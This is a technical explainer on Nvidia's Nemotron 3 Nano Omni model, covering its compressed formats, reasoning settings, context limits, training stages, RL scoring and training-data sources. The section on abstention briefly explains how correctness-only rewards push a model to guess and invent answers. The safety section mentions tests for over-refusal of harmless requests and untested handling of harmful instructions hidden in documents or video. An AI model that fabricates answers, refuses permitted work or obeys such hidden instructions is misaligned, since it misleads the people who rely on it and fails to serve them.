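The full-precision version, BF16, uses 16 bits for each parameter. FP8 uses 8 bits for most of the backbone. NVFP4 uses 4 bits for the routed experts, which hold more than 90% of the backbone's parameters, and 8 or 16 bits for everything else.

| | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 61.5 GB | 32.8 GB | 20.9 GB |
| Routed experts | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
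| Shared experts, main Mamba-2 matrices, attention output | 16 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Rest of the backbone | 16 bits | 8 or 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Encoders and projectors | 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Smallest GPU Nvidia lists | H100, 80 GB | L40S, 48 GB | RTX 5090, 32 GB |

A 4-bit number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. To cover the real range of the weights, each group of 16 shares a scale, and each matrix has one more:

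weight ≈ 4-bit number × group scale × matrix scale

If the two scales multiply to 0.01, a weight of 0.023 rounds to 2 × 0.01, or 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 rounds to 0.04. Because every group has its own scale, one large weight reduces the precision of at most 15 others. The group scales add half a bit per weight.

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* gives no reason for leaving the encoders and projectors at 16 bits. One likely reason is that cutting the two encoders, which have about 1.2 billion parameters in total, to 4 bits would save less than 2 GB. Any resulting error would also affect everything the backbone does with the image or sound. The backbone that interprets the encoders' vectors is still compressed, so the conclusion in Mori's (2026) *I tried running NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni on DGX Spark* that compression doesn't degrade the quality of the input is true only of the vectors themselves.

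Nvidia's main comparison, with reasoning off, shows very small losses:

| Test | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc | 46.10 | 45.84 | 45.78 |
| CharXiv, reasoning part | 49.10 | 48.05 | 47.95 |
| OCRBench-V2, Chinese | 52.00 | 50.24 | 50.39 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions about images) | 84.20 | 85.62 | 85.27 |
| Video-MME | 70.80 | 69.40 | 69.60 |
| DailyOmni | 74.50 | 74.06 | 74.23 |
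| WorldSense | 55.20 | 54.40 | 54.60 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 60.58 | 60.21 | 60.18 |
| OpenASR, word error rate (lower is better) | 5.95 | 5.97 | 5.95 |

The shorter version in Nvidia's model card, which leaves out two of the 11 tests, also shows an average loss of about 0.4 points. Some scores rise by a point after compression, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. FP8 is no more accurate than NVFP4 in this comparison, even though it takes up 50% more space.

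NVFP4 did less well in the video tests described earlier. Nvidia ran them on both formats, and NVFP4 scored about 3 points lower than BF16 on DailyOmni. The table shows the results with 256 frames and both Conv3D and EVS.

| Test | Uses sound? | Main comparison, BF16 → NVFP4 | Video tests, BF16 → NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | Yes | 74.5 → 74.2 | 73.5 → 70.7 |
| WorldSense | Yes | 55.2 → 54.6 | 54.4 → 52.7 |
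| Video-MME | No | 70.8 → 69.6 | 70.7 → 70.2 |
| LongVideoBench | No | – | 66.6 → 66.5 |

The technical report doesn't explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to be the cause, because each video test score is an average of three runs and the DailyOmni loss is between 2.6 and 4.0 points in all eight pairs of results. The BF16 scores on DailyOmni are similar in both comparisons, so the difference probably comes from the NVFP4 version or how Nvidia ran it. The larger losses are on the two tests that use sound, so anyone who wants NVFP4 for video with sound should first compare it with BF16 or FP8 on their own clips.

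Nvidia says it tested the compressed versions on 25 benchmarks and found a median loss of less than 1%, but it lists results for only 13, none of them text-only. Both comparisons also had reasoning turned off. Small errors could add up over thousands of tokens of reasoning, but no published result shows whether they do.

NVFP4 is faster as well as smaller. On a B200 chip answering questions about single images, it generated 18,200 tokens per second across all users, compared with 2,400 for BF16, when each user received 150 per second. The gain is much smaller for one person on a desktop machine. Mori measured 57 tokens per second with NVFP4 and 51 with FP8 on a DGX Spark. NVFP4 also does little to shorten the initial wait on a long video. With Conv3D and EVS on, it cut the wait only from 5,313 to 5,083 milliseconds.

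NVFP4 is therefore the natural first choice on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can calculate with 4-bit numbers directly. FP8 suits older chips such as the L40S. BF16 is useful for checking suspicious answers from a compressed version. It was also the only version that SGLang, another program for running models, supported at release.

If the chosen version is too large, the server runs out of memory when it starts or can handle only a few requests at once. Mori left BF16 out of the DGX Spark tests partly because of an estimated 10 GB key-value cache at 32,768 tokens. One request of that length needs only about 0.2 GB by the layer sizes given earlier, so BF16 should fit in the machine's 128 GB, though it would run more slowly. Too much compression is harder to notice because the server runs normally but gives a few more wrong answers.

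### Turning reasoning on or off

Reasoning is on by default, and users can turn it off by setting `enable_thinking` to false in a request. Turning it off usually affects accuracy far more than lowering the numerical precision does. On MMLongBench-Doc, going from BF16 to NVFP4 lowers the score by 0.3 points, while turning reasoning off lowers it by 11.4.

| Test | What it asks | Off | On | Change |
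|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-Reasoning | Solve problems that depend on text in an image | 22.2 | 54.1 | +31.9 |
| MMMU | Answer university-level questions with images | 55.2 | 70.8 | +15.6 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Answer questions about long documents | 46.1 | 57.5 | +11.4 |
| RefCOCO | Locate a described object in a photograph | 80.6 | 90.5 | +9.9 |
| DocVQA | Answer questions about a scanned page | 93.3 | 95.6 | +2.3 |
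| ScreenSpot-Pro | Locate a described item on a screen | 59.3 | 57.8 | −1.5 |
| OCRBench | Read text in many kinds of image | 88.3 | 86.6 | −1.7 |
| TextVQA | Answer questions about text in photographs | 85.1 | 81.0 | −4.1 |

Reasoning helps most when the model has to work something out from what it reads. It can hurt when the answer is a word or number that only needs copying. Nvidia doesn't explain why, but the extra reasoning may replace a correct first reading with a wrong one. The problem was worse in the predecessor, whose TextVQA score fell from 85.4 to 76.1 with reasoning on. The type of task is only a rough guide, though, since reasoning helps the model find objects in photographs but not items on a screen.

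With an invoice, a user would turn reasoning off to copy the total and on to check whether it matches the items. Nvidia recommends turning reasoning off for transcription.

At the speed Mori measured on the DGX Spark, generating 16,384 tokens of reasoning would take almost five minutes. At 500 tokens per second, a B200 would take about 33 seconds.

An empty answer is a common sign of a wrong setting. Mori set a limit of 300 output tokens and asked for a two-sentence description of a video, and the model used all 300 on reasoning. With reasoning off, it answered in 13 tokens. If the server isn't set to separate reasoning from answers, the reasoning appears in the answer field, which can break a program that expects only JSON there.

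### Limiting the reasoning

A reasoning budget caps the number of tokens the model can spend before it has to answer. Nvidia recommends the following split of 20,480 output tokens:

| Part of the output | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | 16,384 |
| Grace period, extra room to finish the reasoning | 1,024 |
| Left for the answer | 3,072 |

Nvidia's sample code shows a simple way to enforce a reasoning budget. It first has the model generate only reasoning, up to the limit. If the reasoning isn't finished by then, the code adds the marker that ends it. The code then sends everything back for the model to continue with the answer.

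The Video-MME comparison mentioned earlier is one of six that Nvidia ran with and without a budget of about 13,000 tokens. The maximum length was 16,384 in both cases.

| Test | No budget | With budget |
|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| MathVista-Mini (mathematics with images) | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| CharXiv, reasoning part | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| RefCOCO | 90.4 | 90.6 |
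| DocVQA, validation set | 95.3 | 95.2 |

Nvidia associates the repetitive reasoning mentioned earlier with unfamiliar tasks, and suggests that the budget may also help by shortening reasoning on easy questions. Repetition fits the test result well as an explanation, since a model stuck in a loop reaches the maximum length without answering. The budget makes it answer before then, and some of those answers will be right. But Nvidia doesn't report how often loops occurred, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from stopping them.

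A reasoning budget that is too small can cut the model off before it reaches a conclusion. For difficult mathematics and programming, Nvidia recommends allowing up to 210,000 output tokens, although its page for the hosted version gives 131,072. An allowance that large leaves little room for documents or recordings.

### Fitting a mixed request into the context window

Suppose a support worker wants to know whether a contract covers a customer's complaint. The evidence is the 40-page contract, a 20-minute phone call and a one-minute silent screen recording, which the model samples at two frames per second with EVS off.

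| Part | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, letter pages at 150 dots per inch | 40 × 2,080 | 83,200 |
| Phone call | 1,200 seconds × 12.5 | 15,000 |
| Screen recording | 60 tubelets × 256, plus about 2,100 for time labels and markers | about 17,500 |
| Question and instructions | | about 200 |
| Reasoning and answer | Nvidia's recommended allowance | 20,480 |
| Total | | about 136,400 |

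(The figure of 2,080 per page is slightly higher than the earlier estimate because vLLM's code rounds each page up to a whole number of patches.)

The request takes up just over half of the model's context window. However, Nvidia's start-up commands set `--max-model-len`, the limit on input and output together, to 131,072 tokens. The request exceeds that by about 5,300 tokens, so vLLM will normally reject it with an error.

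Raising the limit is better than cutting the input. The key-value cache for the whole request takes up only about 0.8 GB, or half that if the server stores it in FP8. If the server has no memory to spare, any one of these changes is enough:

| Change | Tokens saved | What the model may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on EVS at 0.5, as in Nvidia's general command | 7,700 | Small changes on the screen |
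| Use one frame per second | 8,800 | Quick clicks |
| Replace the call with a transcript | 10,800 | Tone of voice and background sounds |
| Turn reasoning off and keep 3,072 tokens for the answer | 17,400 | Conclusions that take several steps |
| Leave out 10 pages | 20,800 | Anything on those pages |
| Convert the pages at 100 dots per inch | 45,400 | Small print |

For this job, it is best to leave out irrelevant pages, since the answer doesn't need them. Turning reasoning off would be a poor choice, because reasoning helps when comparing a complaint with a contract. Lowering the resolution saves the most, but 10-point type would shrink from about 21 pixels high to 14, and contracts often contain type smaller than 10-point.

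A transcript also helps because the full request, even when it fits in the window, is much longer than Nvidia's training examples with sound, which had at most 49,152 tokens. The worker could have the model transcribe the call in a separate request, then send the transcript with the contract and the recording.

Nvidia's command for the DGX Spark also allows only one image per request, so the server would reject the 40 pages however few tokens they took. The user has to raise that limit too.

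Requests with too many pages can also go wrong without returning an error. If the images alone exceed the limit, vLLM's code shrinks them all in proportion until they fit. It leaves room for the prompt's text but not for the answer. With the limit at 131,072 tokens, a 100-page contract would shrink from 150 dots per inch to roughly 118, leaving fewer than 4,000 tokens for everything else. A request with the recommended reasoning allowance would then fail. With reasoning off and a limit of 1,024 output tokens, it would go through, and the only sign of a problem might be a misread figure in the small print. Resending that page by itself would show whether the shrinking caused the mistake.

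## Training the model in stages

Nvidia began with a backbone that could already reason, write code and follow instructions, and had to teach it to use pictures and sound. This training can go wrong in two ways.

One danger is that training on billions of tokens of image questions can make a model worse at programming, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its answers to the current examples, and nothing in that process protects skills those examples don't use. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* describes this loss in the model's predecessor. Its backbone scored 70.0 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but only 50.9 after the first main stage of visual training, even though more than a third of that stage's tokens were text. Nvidia had to add a stage of 15 billion tokens of code reasoning, which brought the score back to 69.8.

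The other danger is noise from a new projector, which starts with random weights and so produces vectors the backbone can't use. Training the backbone at that point would adjust it to meaningless input and might damage useful skills. Nvidia therefore freezes the backbone, keeping its parameters fixed, until each new projector produces usable vectors.

### Seven stages of supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example has an input *x* and a given answer *y*. Training raises the probability of that answer by reducing the loss:

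*L* = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* describes seven stages, numbered from 0. Any part not listed in the table stayed frozen.

| Stage | Parts trained | Context length | Examples | Tokens | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vision projector | 16K | 9.35 million | 15.5 billion | 1,700 |
| 1 | Vision projector, vision encoder, backbone | 16K | 86.3 million | 214.8 billion | 2,500 |
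| 2 | Audio projector | 16K | 59.2 million | 11.4 billion | 190 |
| 3 | Audio projector, audio encoder | 16K | 242 million | 100.5 billion | 420 |
| 4 | Everything | 16K | 30.5 million | 57.3 billion | 1,900 |
| 5 | Everything | 48K | 6.08 million | 33.5 billion | 5,500 |
| 6 | Everything except the audio encoder and projector | 256K | 0.62 million | 34.0 billion | 55,000 |

The counts include repeated examples and the tokens of the inputs, and they add up to about 467 billion tokens. (The model card gives a larger total.)

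**Stage 0** trains the vision projector to produce vectors that the existing backbone can use. The training examples include captions, document pages and screenshots. Because only the projector changes, Nvidia can use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 20 times higher than in the next stage.

**Stage 1** develops most of the model's visual skill and uses nearly half of all the tokens. The vision encoder adapts to documents and screens, and the backbone learns to reason about the encoder's output. This is also the first stage in which the backbone can forget what it already learned, so Nvidia mixes in text examples from the backbone's earlier training. Nvidia doesn't say what share of the total these examples make up.

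**Stage 2** does for the audio projector what stage 0 did for the vision projector, using recordings of speech and their transcripts.

**Stage 3** also trains the audio encoder, and adds music and other sounds to the speech data. It has more than half of all the examples but less than a quarter of the tokens, because most of the clips are short. The backbone and the vision encoder stay frozen in stages 2 and 3, so the 112 billion tokens of audio training don't change how the model responds to requests with only text and images.

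**Stage 4** is the first to train everything together and the first in which the backbone adapts to sound. Images supply 53% of the tokens, audio 22%, video without sound 15%, text 6% and video with sound 3%. The learning rate is a fifth of that in stage 1, which limits how much each batch can change the model.

**Stage 5** triples the context length and moves to longer videos. Video with sound supplies about half of its tokens, or 17 billion, up from 1.6 billion in stage 4. Across all seven stages, only about 4% of the tokens come from video with sound. That may be one reason for the model's weak results on EvaOmni, which requires evidence from both sound and video.

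**Stage 6** extends the context to its full length, mainly by training on long documents. These take a lot of computing resources, so it makes sense to teach most skills on short examples first. Nvidia had to split each sequence into 16 parts across its chips, up from two in stage 5.

Nvidia says it froze the audio parts in stage 6 to concentrate on long documents and text. The stage has no audio examples, but training still changes the backbone, so the model could become worse at interpreting sound even though its audio encoder stays the same. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*Valley3*, 2026) found this effect in a model for online shopping. When they added text-only examples to a late stage of visual training, the score on the audio test MMAU fell from 76.8 to 68.1, although the audio parts were frozen. Adding audio examples as well brought it back to 76.2. Nvidia doesn't report audio scores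 before and after stage 6, but it trains the model on audio again later, during reinforcement learning.

### Evidence on the order of the stages

Nvidia says the staged approach reduced forgetting and made training more stable, but it reports no comparison with a different order or with training on everything at once.

In the closest test, Chen and colleagues added an audio encoder to a model that could already interpret images. They trained one version on 2.3 million audio examples, then on 2.4 million visual ones with a little audio mixed in. They trained the other version on all the examples together.

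| Test | Audio, then vision | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about shopping images | 67.2 | 53.6 |
| General questions about images | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| MMAU (audio) | 76.8 | 75.4 |

The staged version did better on all three, but the order may not be the only reason. Its vision parts were frozen during the audio stage, while the other version trained every part throughout. The staged version also trained on the shopping images last, which may have helped it on the shopping test.

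*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, offers evidence against training in stages. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text, image understanding and image generation, using one trillion tokens for each model. None of the six possible orders matched joint training on visual tasks, and mixing in 12.5% of earlier material helped only slightly.

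In another experiment, the researchers trained on text alone for up to 800 billion tokens before introducing images. The later the images came, the worse the model did on most visual tests. Some of that loss arose because the total amount of training was fixed, so a later start left less room for image data. But even among models given the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training, those with more text training beforehand paid less attention to the image and relied more on the surrounding text. The researchers call this "vision laziness".

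Nemotron 3 Nano Omni started training on images extremely late, after its backbone had trained on 25 trillion tokens of text. It might therefore rely too much on text, though nobody has tested this. Starting from scratch would have meant giving up the finished backbone. The Meta and Oxford models were also much smaller and didn't process sound.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Chen's group started with a finished model, as Nvidia did, and found that a new encoder benefits from a separate training stage. The warning in the Meta and Oxford study is against keeping the types of input apart throughout training, and Nvidia combines them in stages 4 and 5.

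There is less evidence on whether vision should come before sound. *Ola* (2025) describes a model that learned text and images first, then video, which it used to connect sight with sound. Its developers regard speech as a variant of text, and video as a variant of images. Nvidia's order has a practical advantage because the backbone changes a great deal in stage 1, and an audio projector trained before then would probably have needed retraining.

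### Five rounds of reinforcement learning

SFT teaches a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Nvidia used five rounds:

| Round | Material | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preference optimisation | Correct and incorrect answers to questions about images | Not given |
| 2. Text | Problems reused from the training of Nemotron 3 Nano and Super | Not given |
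| 3. Image | Charts, documents, mathematics, puzzles and clicks on screens | About 74,000 |
| 4. Omni | Images, video, audio and text | About 120,000 |
| 5. Text again | The same kinds of problem as in round 2 | Not given |

For preference optimisation, Nvidia generates several answers to each question before training, labels each one correct or incorrect, and keeps this set fixed throughout. Training combines two losses. One makes a correct answer more likely relative to an incorrect one, and the other treats each answer separately as good or bad.

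The text rounds change only the backbone, and within it Nvidia freezes the table that turns each text token into a vector. The projectors have learned to produce vectors that work alongside those in the table, so changing the table could make the two less compatible.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how Nvidia trained the original backbone on all the automatically checked problems at once, which improved the different skills evenly. Nvidia then used another language model to judge the quality of chat answers. The omni-modal model's text rounds also combine checked problems with training on human preferences. Nvidia doesn't explain why the last round uses text, but it could repair some of the damage from the image and omni rounds.

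In a post for developers, Nvidia reports more than 2.3 million answers across 25 environments, each a set of problems with a way to score the answers. Only three of the 25 have public data, according to *Stage 1*, Nvidia's guide to its public RL recipe.

### How a group of answers gets its scores

Most of the scorers are simple programs. The shares below are for the omni round.

| Type of answer | Share of prompts | How the program scores it |
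|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 34% | Checks the chosen letter |
| Short text | 31% | Compares it with the expected text |
| Mathematics | 26% | Checks whether two expressions are equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5 |
| Click on a screen | 6% | Gives less reward the farther the click is from the target |
| Transcript of speech | 3% | Gives 1 minus the word error rate |

A transcript with one wrong word in 20 therefore scores 0.95. The last two scorers give partial credit, so the model can learn from a near miss. If all its clicks miss a button, the closest ones still score highest.

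In the image round, the reward also depends on format. The model should write one block of reasoning and then one final answer in a box. Extra boxes reduce the format score, but the model still gets credit for a correct answer.

Suppose the model has to find the year in which sales peaked on a chart. Nvidia generates 16 answers per prompt, and four of them are correct here. The example gives the format a weight of 0.1, a setting from the *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* guide for Nvidia's RL software, and assumes that an extra box halves the format score:

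*r* = 0.9 × outcome + 0.1 × format

The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.39.

| Answers | Outcome | Format | Reward *r* | Advantage *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.76 |
| 1 correct, with an extra box | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | +1.63 |
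| 10 wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.53 |
| 2 wrong, in the wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.79 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Correct answers are rare in this group, so each one has a strong effect. If all 16 answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt.

That is why Nvidia filters prompts by difficulty. For the image round, it has the model answer each prompt eight times and keeps the prompt only if the pass rate is below 80%. For the omni round, it keeps prompts with a pass rate between 10% and 90%, or between 30% and 70% for questions about audio. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, all the answers in a group of 16 will be wrong 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶). With a 30% chance, this happens in about one group in 300.

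### Why Nvidia scores whole answers

Generating thousands of answers is slow, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, so the algorithm needs to limit how much those old answers can change it.

Nvidia uses an adapted version of Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), but doesn't say what it changed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, measure how much the probability of a whole answer *y* has changed, averaged over its |*y*| tokens:

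*s* = (*p*_new(*y*) / *p*_old(*y*))^(1/|*y*|)

Training then increases the average over the group of:

min(*s* · *A*, clip(*s*) · *A*)

Here clip(*s*) holds *s* within a narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in their experiments. A good answer stops affecting the update once it has become likely enough to push *s* above the upper limit, as does a bad answer once it has become unlikely enough to push *s* below the lower limit.

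An older method, GRPO, calculates a separate ratio for each token. This causes trouble in a mixture of experts, because an update can change which experts the router selects. In a Qwen model of the same size as Nemotron's backbone, Zheng and colleagues found that about 10% of the experts used for an answer changed after each update. Such a change can sharply alter a single token's probability. If one token's probability halves in a 5,000-token answer and the others stay the same, GRPO's ratio for that token is 0.5, while GSPO's ratio for the whole answer is 0.99986. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GSPO trained stably without the extra step that GRPO needed to keep the choice of experts fixed.

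The ratio may matter less than the limit on it. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two training runs of a Qwen model of that size, one that weighted answers by *s* and one that didn't. Both kept the clipping, and the model learned at almost the same rate in each. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Learning to abstain, and safety

If a scorer rewards only correct answers, guessing always has a better expected score than admitting uncertainty. A random choice among four options scores 0.25 on average, while "I can't tell from this image" scores 0. A model trained this way may invent a total for an invoice that it can't read.

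To counter this, Nvidia included about 4,000 prompts in the omni round, about 3% of the total, that the model can't answer from the evidence or whose question doesn't match the media. The image round has a small set of these prompts too. Nvidia doesn't explain how it scores the answers, and the technical report has no test of how often the model abstains when it should or refuses a question it could have answered. It's worth testing the model with some unreadable pages if it will be used on poor scans.

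Safety data makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in stages 4 and 5. Stage 4 has about 14,000 text and 9,000 image safety examples, and stage 5 adds 45,000, including material from Nemotron 3 Super. Nvidia lists safety as a goal of RL for text, images and video, but not for audio.

Nvidia's model card describes several kinds of safety testing:

- AEGIS covers 13 categories of harmful content. The model has to score at least 95% overall, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors.
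- Garak, RTVLM and VLGuard test for other weaknesses, including unsafe responses to images.
- Nvidia's own tests cover child safety and dehumanising content.
- Reviewers check every response about suicide or self-harm.
- A separate test checks whether the model refuses harmless requests.

Nvidia ran safety tests with reasoning both on and off. The card gives the pass mark for AEGIS but not the model's score, so outsiders can't tell by how much it passed. The technical report does give one safety result, a score of 100 on the part of VoiceBench that contains harmful spoken requests, compared with 97.2 for Qwen3-Omni. This is reassuring for direct requests, but it is little evidence of how the model handles harmful instructions hidden in a document or a video.

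### How much text ability survived

Nvidia's own comparison only partly supports its conclusion in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* that the model improved on images, video and audio "while retaining the text reasoning performance" of its backbone.

| Test | What it asks | Backbone | Omni | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.1 | 82.1 | −7.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 68.3 | 63.2 | −5.1 |
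| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 33.3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 78.3 | 77.3 | −1.0 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.8 |
| TauBench V2, telecom | Customer service with software tools | 42.2 | 42.7 | +0.5 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | 35.9 | 41.0 | +5.1 |

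The average fell by only 0.9 points, and most of the smaller changes could be noise. "Retaining" fairly describes the results for general knowledge, science and tool use, but it is too generous for mathematics and programming, which are central to text reasoning. On AIME, the share of wrong answers rose from 10.9% to 17.9%. That is a difference of only about two of the test's 30 problems, but Nvidia averaged eight runs. The LiveCodeBench score is less certain because it comes from a single run.

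The gain on long texts may come from stage 6, and the text rounds of RL may have helped the model follow instructions. Nvidia published the predecessor's text scores after each stage but hasn't done so for this model, so it's unclear which stages caused the losses or how much RL recovered.

A shortage of text in the later SFT stages is one plausible cause. Text makes up only 6% to 9% of the tokens in stages 4 to 6, and there is no separate stage for recovering programming skill. The predecessor had such a stage and finished 0.6 points below its backbone on LiveCodeBench.

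Nvidia has since used a much larger share of text in at least one other model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a compressed version of a larger vision-language model whose SFT data was 52.5% text. The figures may not be directly comparable, because Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's totals count every input token and images use a lot of them.

The original text-only backbone is the better choice for difficult mathematics or programming that involves no images or sound. Anyone who trains the omni-modal model further, for example on invoices, should include some text and audio examples and test both skills after each stage, because the model can get worse at code or speech while its score on invoices rises.

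## Where the training data came from

Nvidia has published two totals for the training data, and they don't match. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* gives 434.1 million samples and 466.9 billion tokens for the seven supervised stages, while Nvidia's model card gives 354.6 million samples and about 717 billion tokens. A sample is one training example, such as a picture with a question and its answer. Only the card breaks its whole total down by type of input:

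| Type of sample | Samples | Tokens | Share of tokens | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and audio | 259.2 million | 143.5 billion | 20.0% | 550 |
| Text and images | 70.1 million | 180.3 billion | 25.2% | 2,600 |
| Text and video without sound | 15.8 million | 239.6 billion | 33.4% | 15,100 |
| Text and video with sound | 8.7 million | 152.5 billion | 21.3% | 17,500 |
| Text only | 0.7 million | 1.0 billion | 0.1% | 1,400 |

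Video supplies 55% of the tokens but only 7% of the samples, because one clip takes far more tokens than a photograph or a spoken sentence. Nvidia started from a finished text model, so the tiny share of text matters less. The model card also seems to leave out some of the text Nvidia used, since the technical report lists about 9 billion text tokens in the last three training stages alone.

### The named sources

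The card names six large sources outside its list of synthetic datasets:

| Source | Content | Samples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiraData | Video clips | 28.3 million | 14.2 billion |
| Granary | Speech with transcripts | 23.4 million | 1.5 billion |
| SIFT-50M | Instructions and questions about speech | 22.8 million | 5.2 billion |
| LAION-DISCO-12M | Music, from a list of YouTube links | 7.5 million | 22.7 billion |
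| "YouTube Video" | Video without sound | 2.1 million | 15.4 billion |
| "YouTube Video and Audio" | Video with sound | 1.2 million | 18.7 billion |

Together the six sources make up 24% of the samples and 11% of the tokens. Nvidia classes Granary and SIFT-50M as private and the other four as public. The card's percentages imply about 292 million private samples in all, so these two sources account for only 16% of them.

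Nvidia labels MiraData's row as text, audio and video, but the row lists more than three times as many samples as the card's total for video with sound. The samples average only 500 tokens each, enough for up to 40 seconds of sound but very little video. Nvidia may have used mainly the soundtracks and counted them as audio.

The YouTube rows are easier to trace because their token counts, 15.39 and 18.73 billion, exactly equal the technical report's totals for video without and with sound in stages 4 and 5. YouTube seems to have supplied all the video in those two stages, unless Nvidia also used the name for video from other sources. The 3.2 million samples come from fewer than 3.2 million videos, because the report's counts include repeats and one video can have several questions.

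### Why the totals are hard to reconcile

The report's total includes repeated samples and input tokens. Nvidia calls the card's token counts estimates and doesn't explain what they include. Leaving out repeats could explain why the card lists fewer samples, but not why it lists 250 billion more tokens.

Much of the difference must come from video. The card lists 392 billion video tokens, but the report's stages would contain only about 250 billion even if stage 1 had been entirely video. Nvidia may have counted frames before Conv3D merges them, or included material that it prepared but never used in full, but it hasn't confirmed either explanation.

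The counts also differ for a single source, Granary. The report lists 59.2 million samples and 11.4 billion tokens from it in stage 2, while the card lists 23.4 million samples and 1.5 billion tokens. Repeated samples could explain the higher sample count, but the report also has three times as many tokens per sample.

Two other figures on the card do match the report's count. Its "~127B tokens" for adapter and encoder training equals the tokens in stages 0, 2 and 3, and its "~124M curated examples" equals the number of samples in stages 1, 4, 5 and 6. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into a modern multimodal model* combines the card's count with the report's when it spreads 717 billion tokens over seven stages. The report's 467 billion is the better figure for how much supervised training the model received, because Nvidia ties it to specific stages.

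### How Nvidia made a video question

About 41.5 million samples, or 12% of the card's total, are synthetic. In most of them, the picture or recording is real and a model wrote the caption, question, answer or reasoning. In some audio samples, the speech is artificial too, because Nvidia had a text-to-speech model read written questions aloud. The card's list of synthetic datasets accounts for about 23 million of the 41.5 million samples.

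For stage 5, Nvidia made questions about video with sound in three steps. The kitchen scene is an invented example.

1. **Cut the video.** A program divides a one-minute cooking video into three clips of 20 seconds.
2. **Describe each clip.** Qwen3-Omni receives the pictures and sound and writes down what happens, perhaps "A cook lifts a red jar. A timer beeps."
3. **Write the question.** OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which handles only text, uses the descriptions to write a question ("What was the cook holding when the timer beeped?"), an answer and the reasoning that leads to it.

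Since gpt-oss-120b never receives the video, it can't correct mistakes in the description. If Qwen3-Omni wrongly describes the jar as blue, the training answer will be "a blue jar", and if it misses the beep, no question will cover it. Nvidia used models to filter its training data in general, but it doesn't mention checking these descriptions against the video. It also doesn't say whether the descriptions include when things happen within a clip. If they don't, the model can learn only roughly from the questions which sounds go with which pictures.

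### How Nvidia made a long-document question

Nvidia gives much more detail about documents in *Training a VLM to Understand Long Documents*, where it describes making about 11.4 million questions and answers. A question about a whole document took five steps:

1. **Collect documents.** Nvidia took PDFs from the public web, company filings, scientific papers and technical manuals. (The card gives the collection period as 2019–2025, but Nvidia added the filings in January 2026 and the manuals in February.)
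2. **Turn the pages into images.** A program keeps all the pages of each document together.
3. **Write a question.** Qwen3.5-397B-A17B receives every page and writes a question that needs evidence from more than one of them, such as the total revenue across four quarterly reports.
4. **Answer it.** A model first scans the pages for relevant material, then works out the answer step by step. Nvidia keeps the reasoning as well as the answer.
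5. **Filter.** A model from a different family scores the result, and Nvidia drops the weakest pairs, about 10% of the samples.

The final score is a weighted average:

score = 0.35 × correct answer + 0.30 × value for training + 0.15 × quality of question + 0.10 × use of the image + 0.10 × format

If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with full marks for everything else still scores 0.65. Whether the filter catches it depends on the cut-off, which Nvidia doesn't give.

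As an extra step for questions about charts and tables, Nvidia first used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to sort 8.2 million web pages by what they showed. It then excluded the 72% that were plain text, decoration such as company logos, or otherwise unsuitable, so that the larger, slower models would not write questions about them.

Nvidia tracked the effect of each change on MMLongBench-Doc during development:

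| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 26 |
| Questions written from the text of a page | 28 |
| Questions written from the image of a page | 37 |
| Stronger teacher model and better prompts | 39 |
| Questions about several pages or whole documents | 53 |
| Better reasoning examples and filtering | 55.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 59.0 |

The released model scores 57.5. Nvidia often changed several things at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of each one. Still, the score on multi-page questions rose from 26 to 44 when Nvidia moved to training on questions about several pages.

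Running the public version of this process won't produce the same data. The recipe in Nvidia's *Long-Document SDG* (synthetic data generation) uses Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking for whole-document questions instead of the newer Qwen3.5 model.

### What the model may inherit from its teachers

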